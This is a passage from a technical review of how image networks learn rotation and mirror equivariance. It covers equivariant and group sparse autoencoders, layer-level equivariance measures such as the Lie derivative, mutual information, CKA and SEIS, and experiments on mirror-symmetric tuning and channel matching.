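where E is the encoder and D the decoder. Multiplying the reconstruction by Mᵖ then gives the activations for the rotated version. The encoder keeps only the K strongest features. It has two layers, because Erdogan and Lucic found that a linear encoder may fail to learn the invariance, but the decoder is linear, as in an ordinary SAE.

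The method is called adaptive because it doesn't assume that the network is perfectly equivariant. M starts as the identity matrix, which is already correct if the layer is invariant, and training changes it only as far as the activations require. Multiplying a feature's dictionary vector by M also shows how that feature changes when the input is transformed. If the vector stays the same, the feature is invariant.

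Erdogan and Lucic compared an equivariant SAE with 2,048 features to three ordinary ones, trained on images in all four orientations. One had 2,048 features, one had 8,192 (enough for four copies of each feature) and one had the same two-layer encoder as the equivariant SAE. They tested the SAEs on 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a certain shape, or contained it in a certain position or orientation. For each question, they used a separate classifier, or probe, with only a few selected features as input.

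When the probes used activations reconstructed from those features, the equivariant SAE beat the ordinary SAEs with linear encoders in every setting. The ordinary SAE with a two-layer encoder matched it only when 32 features were active. The more flexible encoder therefore explains some of the advantage, but apparently not all of it. When the probes used the feature strengths directly, the equivariant SAE did best at detecting shapes but worse on questions about orientation, which its features ignore by design.

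Mᵖ may reveal the rotation, which weakens the results on reconstructed activations as it does Erdogan and Lucic's other experiments. The equivariant SAE also generally reconstructed activations less accurately at a given sparsity. It needs a reference version of every image, which would be an arbitrary choice for a tissue sample with no right way up. Erdogan and Lucic call the results preliminary and note that they come from small models, artificial images and a group with only four elements. They don't know whether one matrix would work as well in a large network.

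### Bundles of dictionary entries

Another line of work looks for multi-dimensional features without using transformations. The blog post *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes one such attempt. Here, "group" means a bundle of dictionary entries, not a symmetry group. Each bundle was meant to span one feature manifold, such as the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week.

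A group SAE encourages this through its sparsity penalty, which squares the feature strengths in each bundle, adds them, takes the square root, and then sums the results over all bundles. Two features with strengths 3 and 4 therefore add 7 to the penalty if they are in different bundles but only 5 if they share one. The SAE can lower the penalty by putting features that are often active together into the same bundle.

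The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 1,600 circles packed into 200 dimensions, with about 16 circles active at a time. Ordinary SAEs found the planes of the circles but split each circle among many entries, and doubling the dictionary size roughly doubled the number of entries per circle. Group SAEs with two entries per bundle also found the right planes, but both entries in a bundle learned the same direction because the penalty is lower for duplicates. One entry with strength 10 has a penalty of 10, while two identical entries, each with strength 5, have a combined penalty of only 7.1. Adding a penalty for similar directions solved this problem. But the SAE still used several bundles for each circle, which defeated the purpose of bundling, and the researchers never really fixed that.

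They then trained group SAEs on the language model GPT-2. The entries in a bundle often had related meanings, and the reconstructions were slightly better than those of a basic SAE with the same sparsity. But the bundles showed little interesting multi-dimensional structure, and clustering the entries of an ordinary SAE might have found the same relationships. The reconstructions from both kinds of SAE showed the months of the year arranged in a circle. The group SAE's features tended to respond to several neighbouring months and the ordinary SAE's features to single months, but both needed many features to cover the circle.

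The post gives several reasons for the disappointment. The researchers had to fix the bundle size in advance, although some features may need more than two dimensions and most may need only one. If two related entries start in different bundles, training does nothing to bring them together. When the researchers scrambled the entries of an SAE trained on artificial data, further training could not sort them back into the right bundles. It was also hard to tell a true multi-dimensional feature from several ordinary features that tend to occur together, because there were only a few confirmed examples to compare against. The researchers lost interest after three months.

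Despite these failures, the approach may still work for vision, where Fel and colleagues had more success with small groups of directions. Rotating images also provides a test that the language experiments lacked. If several dictionary entries belong to one circle of orientations, rotating the image should move the activity around that circle predictably, while features that merely occur together would not be expected to show this pattern.

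## Measuring the equivariance of a whole layer

Researchers who compare hundreds of networks, or follow one network through training, can't inspect every feature, so they need a single number for how close a layer comes to equivariance. The available scores differ mainly in what they assume about the output action, the rule for how the layer's output changes when its input is transformed. Assuming the wrong action can give a perfectly equivariant layer a bad score, but almost every layer passes if any action is allowed.

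### Choosing the rule in advance

The most direct score follows from the definition. For an image x and a transformation g, the equivariance error is

‖f(gx) − g·f(x)‖²,

averaged over many images and transformations. To compute it, one has to say what g does to the activations.

In a convolutional layer, the usual choice is to rotate each feature map along with the image and keep the channels (the neurons' separate maps) in their original order. This is wrong for a family of rotated detectors. In the earlier example, the four curve detectors' responses to an image are 9, 3, 0 and 1, and they become 1, 9, 3 and 0 after a quarter turn. These responses are at the centre of rotation, where rotating the maps changes nothing, so the usual rule predicts 9, 3, 0 and 1 again. The squared error is 64 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 110. Predicting zero for all four detectors would give a smaller error, 91, and the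 correct permutation of the channels would give 0.

Kvinge and colleagues generalise the direct error to the average of

m(f(gx), g·f̂(x)),

where m is any measure of distance and f̂(x) is the average of f over the transformations that should leave the output unchanged. In a test for invariance, f̂(x) is therefore the average over the whole orbit, and the original image has no special status. They use three versions:

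| Version | What it compares | Assumed output action |
|---|---|---|
| Channelwise | Feature maps in a hidden layer | Each map rotates, and channels keep their order |
| Latent space | Activation vectors just before the classifier | None |
| Softmax | Final class probabilities | None |

The versions can give conflicting results for the same network. On images unlike the training data, untrained networks had more invariant class probabilities than trained ones but the least invariant latent features. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for any image. The latent-space score corrects for this by dividing by the typical distance between different images. The choice of distance also affects the results. Networks with built-in rotation equivariance had more invariant latent features than ordinary ones by Euclidean distance, but less invariant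 ones by cosine similarity.

In their main experiment, Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, and all reached over 98% accuracy. The latent features and class probabilities became more invariant during training, but the channelwise score barely improved after a small jump at the start. They conclude that these networks acquire invariance in their final layers rather than through a series of equivariant layers, at least under the simple action that rotates each channel separately.

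That qualification matters because a network could learn rotated copies of every filter and still fail the channelwise test. The networks in which Bökman and Kahl found mirrored twins could fail it too. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, by contrast, uses a measure that matches channels first. There is also a theoretical reason not to fix the action in advance. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a network that is equivariant from input to output has an equivalent version with equivariant layers. The theorem guarantees some action on each hidden layer, but not necessarily the one a researcher would guess. Kvinge and colleagues call for a measure that doesn't require specifying the hidden action.

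### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, study very small transformations. Let gₜ be a rotation by the angle t. They rotate the image by t, apply the network, rotate the output back and measure how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹·f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

If f is equivariant, the two rotations cancel, so the derivative Lf is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over images, divided by the number of outputs.

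If the derivative is zero for every image, f is equivariant to rotations of any size, because a large rotation is a series of tiny ones. A small but nonzero derivative doesn't guarantee this, so a classifier may tolerate a one-degree tilt and still fail on upside-down photographs. The method also can't test for mirrored pairs of features, because no series of tiny changes within the group leads from an image to its reflection.

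Its main advantage is that it obeys the chain rule, so it can trace the error to individual layers. If a network applies h and then f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J·(Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces. The second is the error from h, which f may amplify or reduce. Repeating this step splits the output's error into one contribution per layer. The sizes of these contributions can add up to more than the total error, because contributions can cancel.

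In convolutional networks, much of the error came from activation functions and from layers that reduce the resolution. Gruver and colleagues attribute both to aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too coarsely looks like a different, coarser one. Suppose a row of eight pixels contains a wave with three full cycles. Keeping every second pixel gives 1, 0, −1 and 0, the same values a one-cycle wave would give. If the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the four samples become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and 0.71. These are the values of the one-cycle wave moved three pixels to the left, when it should have moved one pixel to the right.

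For horizontal shifts, aliasing produces a squared Lie derivative of

(2π)² Σ Hₙ²(alias(n) − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles and alias(n) is the number of cycles it appears to have after sampling. In the example, alias(3) is −1, with the minus sign marking the reversed direction, so the wave's energy is multiplied by 16. Waves coarse enough to survive the sampling contribute nothing.

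Activation functions cause aliasing less visibly. ReLU acts on each position separately, so shifting an image by a whole number of pixels causes no error. But ReLU cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave, and the resulting corners contain detail too fine for the grid. This causes errors when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, so scores that use only whole-pixel shifts don't detect them.

In vision transformers, the initial division into patches contributed the largest share of the error, and the rest was spread evenly over the other non-linear layers. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which supports aliasing as a common cause.

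### Transformers against convolutional networks

Gruver and colleagues applied the score to 410 pretrained image classifiers. The more accurate a classifier was, the less its output tended to change under small shifts, rotations and shears. Among networks of similar accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers (networks that use fully connected layers in place of attention). A trained transformer can therefore be more equivariant to shifts than a convolutional network, even though only the convolutional network has this equivariance built in.

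Training and scale mattered more than blurring the feature maps before reducing their resolution, a well-known architectural remedy for aliasing. Larger models, more data and better training recipes all lowered the equivariance error further. One successful recipe relied heavily on blending pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to equivariance. In another test, a transformer pretrained on ordinary images and fine-tuned on rotated digits had a classification error rate of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for an early group-equivariant network and 0.68% for the best equivariant design. However, the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images. The gap was similar for transformers and convolutional networks.

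These comparisons concern the networks' outputs, which are class probabilities. They assume that transforming the input should leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scores measure the invariance of the output and don't show whether the hidden layers contain shifted or rotated copies of features.

The link with accuracy may also be partly automatic. Accurate classifiers tend to be confident, and when one class has a probability near 1, small changes in the preceding activations hardly alter it. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels, so the result doesn't depend on tiny transformations. But one of their checks measured how often the predicted class stayed the same, which also favours accurate networks because two correct predictions always agree.

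### Mutual information and two small filters

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) presents a test that doesn't assume how the transformation acts on the layer's output. If a layer is equivariant, its output for an image determines its output for the transformed image, and vice versa, whatever rule relates the two. This is Shakerinava and colleagues' condition for equivariance, and mutual information can measure how closely a layer meets it.

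Let Y be the layer's output for a randomly chosen image and Y′ its output for the transformed image. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the average number of bits needed to identify Y. The conditional entropy H(Y|Y′) is the number still needed by someone who knows Y′. The mutual information I = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′) is the difference, and its normalised version is

NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

If the layer is equivariant, each output determines the other, so both conditional entropies are zero and NMI is 1. An NMI below 1 for any transformation in the group therefore rules out exact equivariance, even if the output action is very complicated.

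Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated this on 4×4 images whose pixels are either −1 or 1. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such images, so they could compute every probability exactly. They compared two standard filters, the Laplacian and Sobel-X. The Laplacian compares each pixel with its four neighbours and looks the same after a quarter turn. Sobel-X subtracts the pixels on the left from those on the right, so it responds to vertical edges. To keep the number of distinct outputs small, they reduced each output value to one of two levels and added the values in each 2×2 quadrant. A quarter turn only moves the quadrants around, so this step preserves any equivariance.

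| Rotation | NMI, Laplacian | NMI, Sobel-X |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0.195 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.195 |

For Sobel-X, identifying an output takes 6.49 bits on average. The output for the same image rotated by a quarter turn provides only 1.27 of those bits, a ratio of 0.195.

On a 3×3 patch, Sobel-X multiplies the left column by −1, −2 and −1, the middle column by 0, and the right column by 1, 2 and 1.

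| Patch | Response | After a clockwise quarter turn | After a half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left column, rest bright | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Dark bottom row, rest bright | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All bright | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two patches both give a response of 0, but after a quarter turn they give 8 and 0, so no rule can predict the new response from the old one alone. A half turn only changes the sign of each response. A researcher who assumed that the filtered image merely rotates with the input would find a large error at 180 degrees, but NMI is 1 there, and nobody has to specify the sign change to compute it.

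An NMI of 1 is weaker evidence than a value below 1. Schlesinger and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for equivariance. On a complete set of images, it shows only that some one-to-one rule connects the outputs, and that rule may be arbitrarily complicated. On a sample of photographs, it may show nothing, because a layer rarely produces exactly the same activations for two photographs. Each activation vector then identifies its photograph and therefore also its partner, so NMI is 1 whether or not the layer is equivariant.

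The 4×4 images already show this problem. When Schlesinger and colleagues used the full 16-bit outputs instead of four sums, the NMI for Sobel-X at 90 degrees rose from 0.195 to 0.510. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs, matching each output with the transformed output of another image. For images without a filter, the shuffled pairs had the full 16 bits of mutual information, as did the correct pairs. The NMI depends on how finely one divides the outputs, so a value of 0.195 does not measure the degree of equivariance.

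### Centred kernel alignment

For real activations, Schlesinger and colleagues replace mutual information with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between images. In its linear form, one takes n images and computes the n × n table of dot products between their activation vectors, after subtracting the average vector. One does the same for the transformed images. If K and K′ are the two tables, then

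CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

which is the cosine similarity of the tables when each is written out as one long list.

An orthogonal output action preserves all dot products, so K and K′ are identical and CKA is 1. A value below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal action, but not with other kinds of action. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron, which responds to a picture and its rotations by 90°, 180° and 270° with 1, 2, 4 and 3. Each quarter turn changes the response by the rule 1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 1, which is an exact output action.

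| | Picture at 0° | At 90° | At 180° | At 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Response after another quarter turn | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0 here. NMI is 1, because each response determines the next. If the layer had a separate neuron for each of the four versions, the action would be a permutation and CKA would be 1 too. In a larger version of this test, Schlesinger and colleagues randomly relabelled the outputs of the Laplacian filter without merging any. CKA dropped almost to the level of shuffled pairs, while the mutual information stayed at its maximum.

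Random relabelling is an extreme case, but trained networks could depart from orthogonality in milder ways. In an exactly equivariant ReLU network, one neuron may detect the mirror image of another's pattern but respond twice as strongly. For example, a left-pointing snout might give the activations (1, 0), a right-pointing one (0, 2), and a blank wall (0, 0). A flip swaps the first two images and leaves the third unchanged. The layer is exactly equivariant on these images, but the CKA between its activations before and after the flip is only 0.64.

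Schlesinger and colleagues argue that orthogonal actions are the important case, because a suitable change of coordinates makes any linear action of a finite group orthogonal. They assume that networks trained on transformed data approximately meet this condition. They also mostly compare networks of the same design, which should cancel some of the error if the condition fails.

A CKA of 1 doesn't prove equivariance either. Suppose all the original photographs are upright, and rotating them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees turns a layer's activation vectors by 10, 50 and 70 degrees. Comparing the activations for each rotation with those for the originals gives a CKA of 1. But if the layer were equivariant with a linear output action, rotating the photographs by 180 degrees would turn the vectors by 10 degrees twice, which makes 20 degrees, not 50. Including rotated photographs among the originals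 would expose the inconsistency.

### The tests on trained networks

Schlesinger and colleagues compared CKA with a version of the local equivariance error on networks that process sets of points in the plane. For both measures, lower values should mean greater equivariance.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation equivariance built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
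| Trained without rotated data | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The local error ranked the untrained network first and the exactly equivariant network last. The exactly equivariant network came last because the assumed output action was wrong. The untrained network came first because its features were almost constant, so a small rotation hardly changed them. CKA put the four networks in the expected order. LieGG, a method that infers a network's symmetries from its gradients, also gave the exactly equivariant network the best score. But LieGG assumes an invariant output, and it failed on a network whose output vectors rotate with the input.

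The larger experiment covered image recognition, colourisation of grey images, and the prediction of fluid flow and of stress in a material. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and simple perceptrons, none with built-in rotation equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues trained each with and without rotated data, using ten random seeds. Training with rotated data raised the final layer's CKA on most tasks but not on colourisation, and they suggest this is because colourisation depends more on texture than on position.

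This shows that training on transformed data usually makes a network's output respond more consistently to the transformation. It doesn't show that the classifiers learned rotated copies of features, because an invariant layer also has a CKA of 1, and an invariant final layer is useful for classifying images. The result is therefore compatible with Kvinge and colleagues' finding that invariance improved near the output while the channelwise score did not.

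CKA can also be close to 1 when the equivariance error is considerable. In a network with built-in rotation equivariance, Schlesinger and colleagues downsampled a feature map without blurring it first. The resulting aliasing raised the relative equivariance error, computed with the known output action, from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA only moved from 0.9994 to 0.9995. Aliasing changes every activation vector a little but leaves the similarities between images almost intact. CKA is therefore poorly suited to finding the errors that Gruver and colleagues traced through the layers.

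### SEIS

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes separate scores for equivariance and invariance. The method treats the positions in a feature map as variables and the maps from all channels and images as observations. It first keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds weighted sums of positions in the original maps that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of positions in the transformed maps.

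The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. If an object moves to the right, a weighted sum centred on its old position can match one centred on its new position, so the correlation stays high. The invariance score also requires the weights to agree. As printed, its formula compares weights from two separately computed coordinate systems, which may not have the same number of dimensions, so the exact values are hard to interpret. In a check on handwritten digits, both scores still behaved as intended. They were near 1 for unchanged activations and near 0 for random ones. When Lin and colleagues shifted, scaled or rotated the activation maps directly, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance fell sharply.

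In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose. Both settled within the first ten epochs. Training with shifted, scaled and slightly rotated images raised the deepest layer's equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and its invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. Lin and colleagues conclude that a network can gain one without losing the other. In networks that label every pixel, shortcuts from early layers to late ones restored some of the equivariance lost in between.

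A pretrained vision transformer had lower equivariance in its early layers (0.44) than the convolutional networks (0.94 for ResNet-101). This seems to contradict Gruver and colleagues, but they tested how stable the final answer is, while SEIS tests whether a linear rule over positions connects the two sets of maps. The transformer's positions are patches 16 pixels wide, and the largest shift in the test was 5% of the image, or 11 pixels for a 224-pixel image. Much of the movement therefore happened within patches, which changes a patch's vector instead of moving it to another position.

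SEIS compares each channel's map with that same channel's map after the transformation, which is a weakness when studying feature families. When an image makes a quarter turn, a curve detector's response moves to another channel in its family. Schlesinger and colleagues tested SEIS on a network with built-in equivariance, in which rotation mixes the channels in this way. The equivariance score dropped as though the information had been lost, even though the network's output action was exact. When they rotated the feature maps without mixing the channels, SEIS detected the equivariance.

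The problem is probably smaller in Lin and colleagues' experiments on trained networks, because they rotated images by at most 15 degrees. Curve detectors have broad tuning, so such a rotation changes their relative responses without shifting the response entirely from one detector to another. Still, a fall in the score with depth could mean either that the network loses spatial information or that it moves the information between channels.

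### Symmetric stimuli and misleading comparisons

CKA is also a common way to compare two networks, or one network at different stages of training. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), shows that symmetry in the images can make equivalent networks look different.

Two networks could each represent orientation with four neurons. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred orientation, with negative values set to zero. The neurons of the first network prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and those of the second prefer 45, 135, 225 and 315. If all orientations are equally common, neither arrangement is better, and both determine the orientation exactly.

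| Stimulus | Responses in the first network | Responses in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

Stimuli 90 degrees apart have a similarity of 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. For these four stimuli, CKA between the networks is 0.82. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the networks had learned different codes.

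The same numbers apply when we compare a single network's activations before and after rotating every stimulus by 45 degrees. The CKA is 1 for quarter turns, which permute the neurons, but 0.82 for a 45-degree turn, which falls halfway between two neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry leaves all the similarities unchanged only if it acts on the activations as an orthogonal map. A ring of detectors need not meet this condition at every angle, even if the detectors are exact rotated copies of one another.

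Adding neurons reduces the effect. With tuning this broad, the similarity between two stimuli can vary by up to (2/n)·tan(π/n) for n neurons when n is a multiple of four. That is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Narrower tuning increases the effect. Training can also leave a network with fewer distinct detectors than neurons. In some simulations, all 15 neurons aligned with only four directions.

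To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons roughly tiled the circle of orientations, starting from a different angle in each run. The starting angle had no clear relation to reconstruction accuracy (correlation 0.03), but two networks had lower CKA the more their starting angles differed (correlation −0.91). In ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, they found that the table of similarities among rotated versions of an image also depends on the angle where the series starts. They present this only to show that the effect can occur in standard networks, because these networks don't necessarily treat all orientations as equivalent.

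The effect can be useful, since a researcher might want to detect that the first network above gives each of the four stimuli its own neuron while the second spreads each over two. But a low CKA between two networks is weak evidence that they do different things. A low CKA between a layer's responses to images and to their rotated versions is similarly weak evidence that the layer has no rotated family, especially at angles that fall between the detectors.

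### From a layer's score to its features

Gruver and colleagues point out that Olah and colleagues' work on learned equivariance depends on inspecting neurons by hand. Layer scores remove that step and allow comparisons across hundreds of networks, but they can't identify the features.

CKA stays the same under any orthogonal mixing of neurons, so, like a fitted linear map, it can't distinguish two mirrored detectors from two neurons that store their sum and difference. A layer can also score high without containing rotated copies of any detector. For example, a layer with only spot detectors would score 1 for rotation.

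An untrained convolutional layer could also score high. If it had a very large number of independent random filters, the similarity between two images would depend almost entirely on how well their pixels match, patch by patch. Rotating both images by 90 degrees preserves that match, so CKA would be close to 1. Not every untrained network scores this high, and the one in the test on sets of points scored only 0.54. Still, a high score is evidence of learned equivariance only if it exceeds the same network's score before training.

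A single score for a layer can also fail to show whether one family of features is equivariant. The ten curve detectors are a small part of mixed3b, which has 480 channels, and CKA depends mostly on the activations that vary most. The layer could score badly because most of its other features have no rotated copies, even if the curve detectors were perfectly equivariant. It could also score well if half of the curve detectors were missing.

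Once feature-level work has proposed the members of a family, researchers could compute the scores for that family alone instead of the whole layer. For the curve detectors, the direct error would test whether rotating the input by 36 degrees shifts each neuron's response to the next neuron. Gaps in the family should partly prevent this. CKA would test whether some other orthogonal transformation describes the change. A large direct error and a CKA near 1 would suggest that the responses change regularly, but not by the assumed permutation.

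## Why networks learn symmetries they were not given

Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture favours rotated or mirrored copies of a filter, so training must produce them. Researchers have looked for causes in the training images, the labels, the size and design of the network, and the randomness of training. Much of their evidence is about a network's outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about feature families.

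### Edges at any angle, animals the right way up

A small patch of a photograph can contain an edge at almost any angle. Suppose a filter for vertical edges helps a network classify images. If edges at 30 degrees are about as common and as informative, the same filter rotated by 30 degrees should help about as much. A duplicate of the vertical filter would add little, but the rotated copy responds to edges that the vertical one misses, so training favors copies at different angles.

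Larger patches are less symmetric. Dogs' heads face left and right in photographs but are rarely upside down, so by the same reasoning a network is more likely to learn mirrored snout detectors than rotated ones, as InceptionV1 does in its middle layers. Training the same network on randomly rotated photographs and looking for rotated snout detectors in its middle layers would test this directly.

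The argument doesn't show whether a network should learn separate detectors for the left-facing and right-facing versions or one detector for both. Experiments with mirrored objects suggest that the answer depends partly on the labels.

### Left and right profiles

Some neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view, a property called mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, by Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, is the most thorough study of this property in artificial networks.

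They rendered 25 three-dimensional models from each of nine categories: cars, boats, faces, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruit and flowers. They showed each model in nine views, 22.5 degrees apart, from one profile to the other. For every model and every layer of AlexNet, they compared the activations for each pair of views, which gave a 9 × 9 table of dissimilarities. Their index of mirror-symmetric tuning is the correlation between this table and its left-right flip, leaving out the frontal view.

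If mirrored views produce the same activations, flipping the table changes nothing and the index is 1. If dissimilarity grows with the angle between two views, the index is negative, and for four views at −90, −45, 45 and 90 degrees it would be −0.81. If a layer's activations don't depend on the viewpoint, the table contains only noise and the index is near 0.

For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index stayed below 0.1 in AlexNet's convolutional layers and then jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. Cars and boats scored high from the first layer onwards because their front and back halves are also roughly symmetric, so even a crude detector responds similarly to a side view and its mirror image. Fruit and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry, scored low throughout. In an untrained AlexNet the index hardly changed from layer to layer, so the jump depends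 on training.

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training makes the last convolutional layer roughly equivariant to reflection, so that a mirrored image produces mirrored feature maps. The next layer then pools each map over all positions, which discards the difference between a map and its mirror image. If f is the convolutional part of the network, g the reflection and h the pooling,

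h(f(gx)) = h(g·f(x)) = h(f(x)).

Replacing the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions gave nearly the same tuning, so the jump doesn't require specially learned weights in that layer. The jump also appeared in several other convolutional networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but not in a vision transformer.

In this explanation, g flips each feature map and keeps the channels in order. A layer with separate detectors for left-pointing and right-pointing noses would not fit, because a reflection would swap the two channels' responses and averaging over positions would not undo this. The result therefore suggests detectors that each respond to both versions of a local feature, such as a nose in profile facing either way. In InceptionV1, such detectors come after the mirrored pairs, when the network combines its left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Mirror-symmetric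 tuning is good evidence that a network has combined the two versions, but it is no evidence that the network first represented them as a mirrored pair.

The tuning depends mostly on local features. Farzmahdi and colleagues estimated which pixels mattered most to a unit's response. The tuning persisted when images kept only the most important quarter of the pixels, and disappeared when those pixels were removed. Shuffling the patches that had been kept destroyed the object's overall shape, but most of the tuning remained.

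### The same images with different labels

Convolution treats horizontal flips, vertical flips and quarter turns alike, but an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was most equivariant to horizontal flips, less to vertical flips and least to quarter turns. The advantage of horizontal flips was smaller in an untrained network, so training contributes to it. The gap between vertical flips and quarter turns was just as large without training. This gap probably comes from the test images, because a quarter turn, unlike a flip, swaps horizontal and vertical edges, which may not be equally common. On random noise, the trained network was still slightly more equivariant to horizontal flips than to the other transformations, while the untrained network showed no equivariance to any of them.

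This could mean that mirrored views in the training images are enough, or that the network must also be trained to give those views the same label. To distinguish these possibilities, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on four sets of small images and tested them on the rendered objects.

| Training images | Labels | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
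| CIFAR-10: animals and vehicles | 10 categories, all with left-right symmetry | Considerable |
| Photographed house numbers | 10 digits, mostly asymmetric | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them flipped | A flipped digit keeps its label | Considerable |
| The same half-flipped set | Flipped digits form 10 extra categories | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images, but only the one that had to treat a 7 and its mirror image as the same digit developed the tuning, so mirrored images alone were not enough. Networks trained on digits or on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles but has no category for people, also showed the tuning for faces. They test transfer better than AlexNet does, because the ImageNet photographs used to train AlexNet include some incidental faces.

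The network with 20 labels may have learned mirrored detectors too. It had to tell a 7 from a flipped 7, and a detector for each would help. But separate detectors give left and right profiles different activations, so the index would not detect them. The experiment shows that labels influence whether a network merges mirrored versions of a feature, but leaves open whether they influence whether the pairs form.

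Baek and colleagues had earlier reported mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues reproduced this result but found that the earlier study's criterion also accepted many units with lopsided tuning. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in a trained network as in an untrained one. So some of these units appear without training, but training increases their number.

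### Matching each channel with its rotated partner

To detect separate copies, a score has to look for a match in other channels. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) define the equivariance of channel c under a transformation g as

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f(gx)_c, g·f(x)_c′).

f(x)_c is the feature map of channel c, g·f(x)_c′ is the map of channel c′ rotated or shifted in the same way as the image, and corr is the Pearson correlation. For a quarter turn, the 90-degree curve detector's map of the rotated image should match the 0-degree detector's rotated map of the original image. The score is then close to 1, even though each detector's own response has changed. A second score measures invariance by allowing only c′ = c. A layer's two scores are averages over its channels, and a gap between them suggests that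 the layer keeps transformed copies of a feature in separate channels.

Earlier studies mostly used cosine similarity, which rises when all the activations are large. In one test network, the cosine scores correlated with activation size at 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the Pearson scores. The Pearson scores were also as expected for two small networks with hand-made filters, one invariant to rotation and the other equivariant.

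Taking the best match among hundreds of channels raises the score even when the channels are unrelated. Several channels can have the same best match, and a channel's best match for a half turn need not be the one reached by two quarter turns. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a family than the full permutation of channels that a group requires. The only rotations the score covers are multiples of a quarter turn, because other angles don't map the grid exactly onto itself.

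Bruintjes and colleagues used the score to test whether rotated copies form because the task demands them. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network, with 20 channels per layer, on handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because they look too much like rotated versions of themselves or of each other. One version of the task had upright digits. In another, the digits appeared at four angles and the network had to ignore the angle. In a third, it had to report both the digit and the angle.

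The three versions gave similar scores until late in the network. In the early and middle layers, equivariance to rotation was much higher than invariance, even when the network had seen only upright digits. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks learn rotated versions of a feature in different channels whether or not the task involves rotation. This agrees with the argument from small patches, since an upright digit already contains strokes at many angles. It also fits the results on mirrored digits, where labels mattered in the later layers. But the comparison needs scores for the same network before training, because random filters would also have partners by chance.

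### Accuracy, augmentation and width

Bruintjes and colleagues also compared six networks pretrained on ImageNet: EfficientNet-B6 and B7, ResNeXt-101, Inception-v3, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They used 2,000 validation images to rank the networks by equivariance and by accuracy. For translation, the two rankings were somewhat correlated in the early and middle layers and matched almost perfectly just before the output. For quarter turns, the rankings showed little correlation anywhere before the final pooling step.

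This is weak evidence that equivariance improves accuracy. With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and these networks also differ in size and design. The rotation result is at least what one would expect, because rotated copies of late features would be of little use for upright photographs.

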